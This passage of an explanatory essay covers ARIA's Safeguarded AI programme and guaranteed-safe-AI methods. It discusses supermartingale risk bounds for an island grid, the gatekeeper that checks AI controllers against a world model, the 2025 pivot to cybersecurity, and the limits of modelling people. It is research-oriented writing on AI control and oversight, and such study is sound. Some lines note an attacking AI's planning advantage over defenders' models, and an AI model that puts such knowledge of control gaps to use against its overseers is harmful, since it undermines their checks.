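At q = 20%, the number in brackets is exactly 1, and for smaller q it is less than 1. So the score never rises on average in any of the three models. Now stop the clock if a blackout occurs, which fixes the score at 1. If the chance of a blackout during the day is P, the average score at the end of the day must be at least P. It also can't be more than the starting score, so

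P ≤ V(10) = 1/4¹⁰ = 1/1,048,576,

which is just under one in a million.

Mathematicians call such a score a supermartingale, and Dalrymple lists it among the types of proof that the programme could use. It serves the same purpose as the insulin pump's invariant, except that it only has to hold on average. Finding a suitable score for a real grid would be very hard, but as with other proofs, an untrusted AI could search for one. This proof also allows the chance of a shortage to change during the day, as long as it never exceeds 20%.

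If the true grid is one of the three candidates, the engineers don't need to know which. Give the models any probabilities w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to 1. The chance of a blackout is then

w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + w₃P₃ ≤ (w₁ + w₂ + w₃) × 1/1,000,000 = 1/1,000,000.

Now suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that all three models are wrong. The proof gives no limit for that case, so the engineers have to allow for a certain blackout:

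P(blackout) ≤ 0.99 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.010001.

The guaranteed limit has risen from one in a million to about one in a hundred, though the true risk may be smaller. If the models are wrong because a hidden fault causes shortages half the time, the chance of a blackout that day is about 31%. The overall risk is then about 3 in 1,000, still 3,000 times the proved limit of one in a million.

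Time makes this worse. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that if a model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a proved property still holds for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 1 in 10,000, this is 99% for a day of 96 periods but only 3% for a year. The paper therefore suggests approving a system for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. Operators could also watch for signs that the model is wrong and switch to a trusted backup.

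### The gatekeeper and ARIA's original plan

Dalrymple wanted AI to do most of the work of building such systems. Some AI models would help experts write the world model and the specification, and people would review every change. Others would train a controller that was easy to verify and search for a proof about it. Operators would use the controller only if a verified proof checker accepted the proof. Dalrymple called this a gatekeeper. Unlike the gates for software agents, which compare each action with fixed rules, it would assess a controller by its predicted effects on the physical world.

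A gatekeeper could also check actions one at a time. Before allowing an action, it would verify that a simple backup controller could very likely still return the system to safety. If the gatekeeper couldn't confirm this in time, the backup would take over immediately. Because the gatekeeper checked the backup before allowing the previous action, the backup could very likely still restore safety, at least according to the model. On the island, it might start emergency generators and disconnect a few factories.

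The programme had three technical areas, and Dalrymple aimed each of them at a common objection:

- **Tools.** Many people doubted that anyone could formally specify safety in the real world. ARIA would fund a language and software that experts in fields such as energy or epidemics could use to do it.
- **Machine learning.** Others thought that a provably safe AI would be uncompetitive. A research team would train a controller with a proved safety limit and show in simulation that it outperformed controllers without one.
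- **Applications.** Some doubted that anybody would use such an AI. ARIA wanted at least one organisation to use it in its real operations.

Dalrymple preferred applications to problems that scientists already understood and in which small errors in the starting data wouldn't ruin the predictions. Balancing an electricity grid might qualify, but predicting what an unfamiliar virus will do to a person would not.

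He also hoped to change how countries and companies compete over AI. In his simplified game-theory model, rivals could rationally agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with safety guarantees. For this to work, the systems would have to make the world safe from rogue AI within 15 years and, in the meantime, provide more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

ARIA set aside £18 million for the machine-learning team and, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, offered another £14.2 million for software tools. In April 2025, the University of Oxford announced in *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) that nine teams across the UK would work on applications, with Oxford researchers leading two major projects.

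### The pivot of November 2025

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning competition shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had expected to reject all the applicants anyway. The last four or five leading AI models had each been more capable than he had predicted, and he thought ordinary models would soon have many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop. When he mentioned this to colleagues, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the competition immediately, which Dalrymple hadn't realised was possible.

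ARIA then dropped its plan to fund another round of physical applications and redirected that area to cybersecurity, but let existing projects finish. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives a further reason for the change. The applications were meant to demonstrate a safer way of offering AI than a general-purpose chatbot. ARIA had based that plan on the possibility that developers would keep AI with dangerous uses off the open market, and it concluded that they had not.

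Dalrymple moved to an advisory role, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced him as director. In May 2026 Ammann published a revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, which moves the £18 million to the tools and says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims mainly to make society harder to attack by helping large numbers of AI agents produce verified software and hardware.

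This brings the programme closer to work that has already succeeded. Kathleen Fisher, who became ARIA's chief executive around the time of the pivot, had led the DARPA programme in which attackers failed to break out of one part of a helicopter's computer. Dalrymple's preferred demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use. In its call for cybersecurity projects, ARIA (2026) argues that removing software flaws would let defenders concentrate on the attacks that remain.

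By December 2026, ARIA had chosen eight cybersecurity projects and given them £22 million. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA had not yet listed any results. Teams that apply under ARIA's current call will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack what they build.

Some of the earlier work has produced models of physical systems. The start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes they described, and is now testing tools with industrial partners. But ARIA has not reported a working grid, or any other physical system, with the guarantee in Dalrymple's thesis. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists several theory projects as closed, while others continue. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

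### Is the pivot evidence that the plan was infeasible?

ARIA says that it still believes in the programme's vision but that faster AI progress changed the best way to pursue it. This plausibly explains why it cancelled the machine-learning team. AI did become much better at writing proofs, as the verification of 123 existing libraries showed in October 2026, so paying one team £18 million to develop similar abilities could easily have been a waste.

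It explains the move away from physical systems less well. If AI had made every part of the plan easier, ARIA could have started work on a grid sooner. Dalrymple answers that AI may transform society within a few years, and that researchers get feedback much faster from software than from infrastructure. That is a good reason to start with cybersecurity. But the world model is also easiest to write for software, because a processor follows published instructions, unlike a city's electricity customers.

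The pivot provides little evidence about whether the mathematics could work, because ARIA stopped before anyone tested whether a controller with a proved limit could outperform ordinary ones, or whether a grid operator would use it. It is stronger evidence against the political part of the plan. A gatekeeper protects people only from AI that passes through it, and companies released powerful models without one while the programme was still working on the theory.

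### Can a world model be accurate enough?

Critics object that the world may be too complicated to model accurately enough. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can include its own uncertainty, so a less reliable model leads to a weaker guarantee. This works only for uncertainty the engineers know about. On the island, they could add a model in which shortages are more common, which would raise the proved limit, but they couldn't add a fault that nobody had imagined.

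The paper also argues that an AI can carry out a complicated plan to harm humanity only if the world is predictable enough to plan in, and that people should then be able to build an accurate model too. But an attacker needs to predict the results of only one successful plan, while the defenders' model has to cover every plan. People also have to be able to audit that model, whereas the attacker's knowledge might be spread through a neural network that nobody can read.

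The paper's most convincing reply is that every approach to AI safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so outsiders can challenge them. The paper adds that a world model may be much simpler than the AI it is used to check, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a strategy for playing it well. That should hold for many engineered systems, but it is less clear for an economy or a human body, because nobody knows all the rules that govern them.

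Using AI to write the models creates another problem, because a proof checker won't detect an assumption chosen to make the proof easier. Ammann writes that the programme is therefore funding better ways for people to examine specifications and assumptions. She also lists as an open question how much the approach depends on the AI agents being reliable and aligned.

### Can anyone model people?

A grid serves people, so a model of it has to account for their behaviour. Dalrymple and his co-authors doubt that anybody can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, and they point out that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. Their solution is for the model to list a range of things each person might do, without predicting which they will do or giving them probabilities. The proof then has to cover all of them.

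Allowing for everything people might do makes the proof more trustworthy but can make the system very expensive. Suppose a million households each own a 3-kilowatt kettle. A model that lets every household switch its kettle on at any time has to include the case where they all do so at once, which would take 3 gigawatts. The grid would need that much power in reserve all day for an event that will almost certainly never happen. The engineers could cut the reserve to 0.3 gigawatts by assuming that at most a tenth of the kettles are ever on together. But that assumption is a prediction about people, and it might fail if too many of them switch on their kettles during a long advertising break in a popular television programme.

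The method works best if the AI can affect people only in a few limited ways, such as by changing how much electricity they receive. If the AI can talk to people, the world model has to include anything it could persuade somebody to do. For a persuasive chatbot with millions of users, a model that broad would probably rule out almost every reply.

### Who approves the specification?

Writing a specification for a grid raises questions that engineers can't answer alone. Lowering the risk of blackouts costs money, and when there isn't enough power, somebody has to decide who loses it. The specification can also use a poor proxy. A grid is stable when its frequency stays close to a fixed value (50 hertz in Britain), but a controller could keep the frequency nearly perfect by disconnecting customers whenever demand rose.

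*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* says that society should ideally choose the acceptable risks through collective deliberation. It argues that formal specifications make this easier, because regulators and the public can examine them before anyone uses the system. Rival countries could also check each other's proofs without trusting each other, much as inspections helped make nuclear treaties possible. ARIA's original plan included a process for affected groups to debate the risks and decide whether to deploy a system. The revised programme still funds research on this, including how to combine the preferences of people who want different things.

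Voting and bargaining can produce a decision that people accept, but they don't remove the disagreement. For a power grid, the choice is at least between a few measurable goals, such as cost and hours without power. A general-purpose AI model has users in many countries who want different things from it, and it can affect them in ways that nobody has listed. Tests can't yet show that such a model lacks a particular harmful ability, and no developer has proved an upper limit on the chance that one will cause serious harm.
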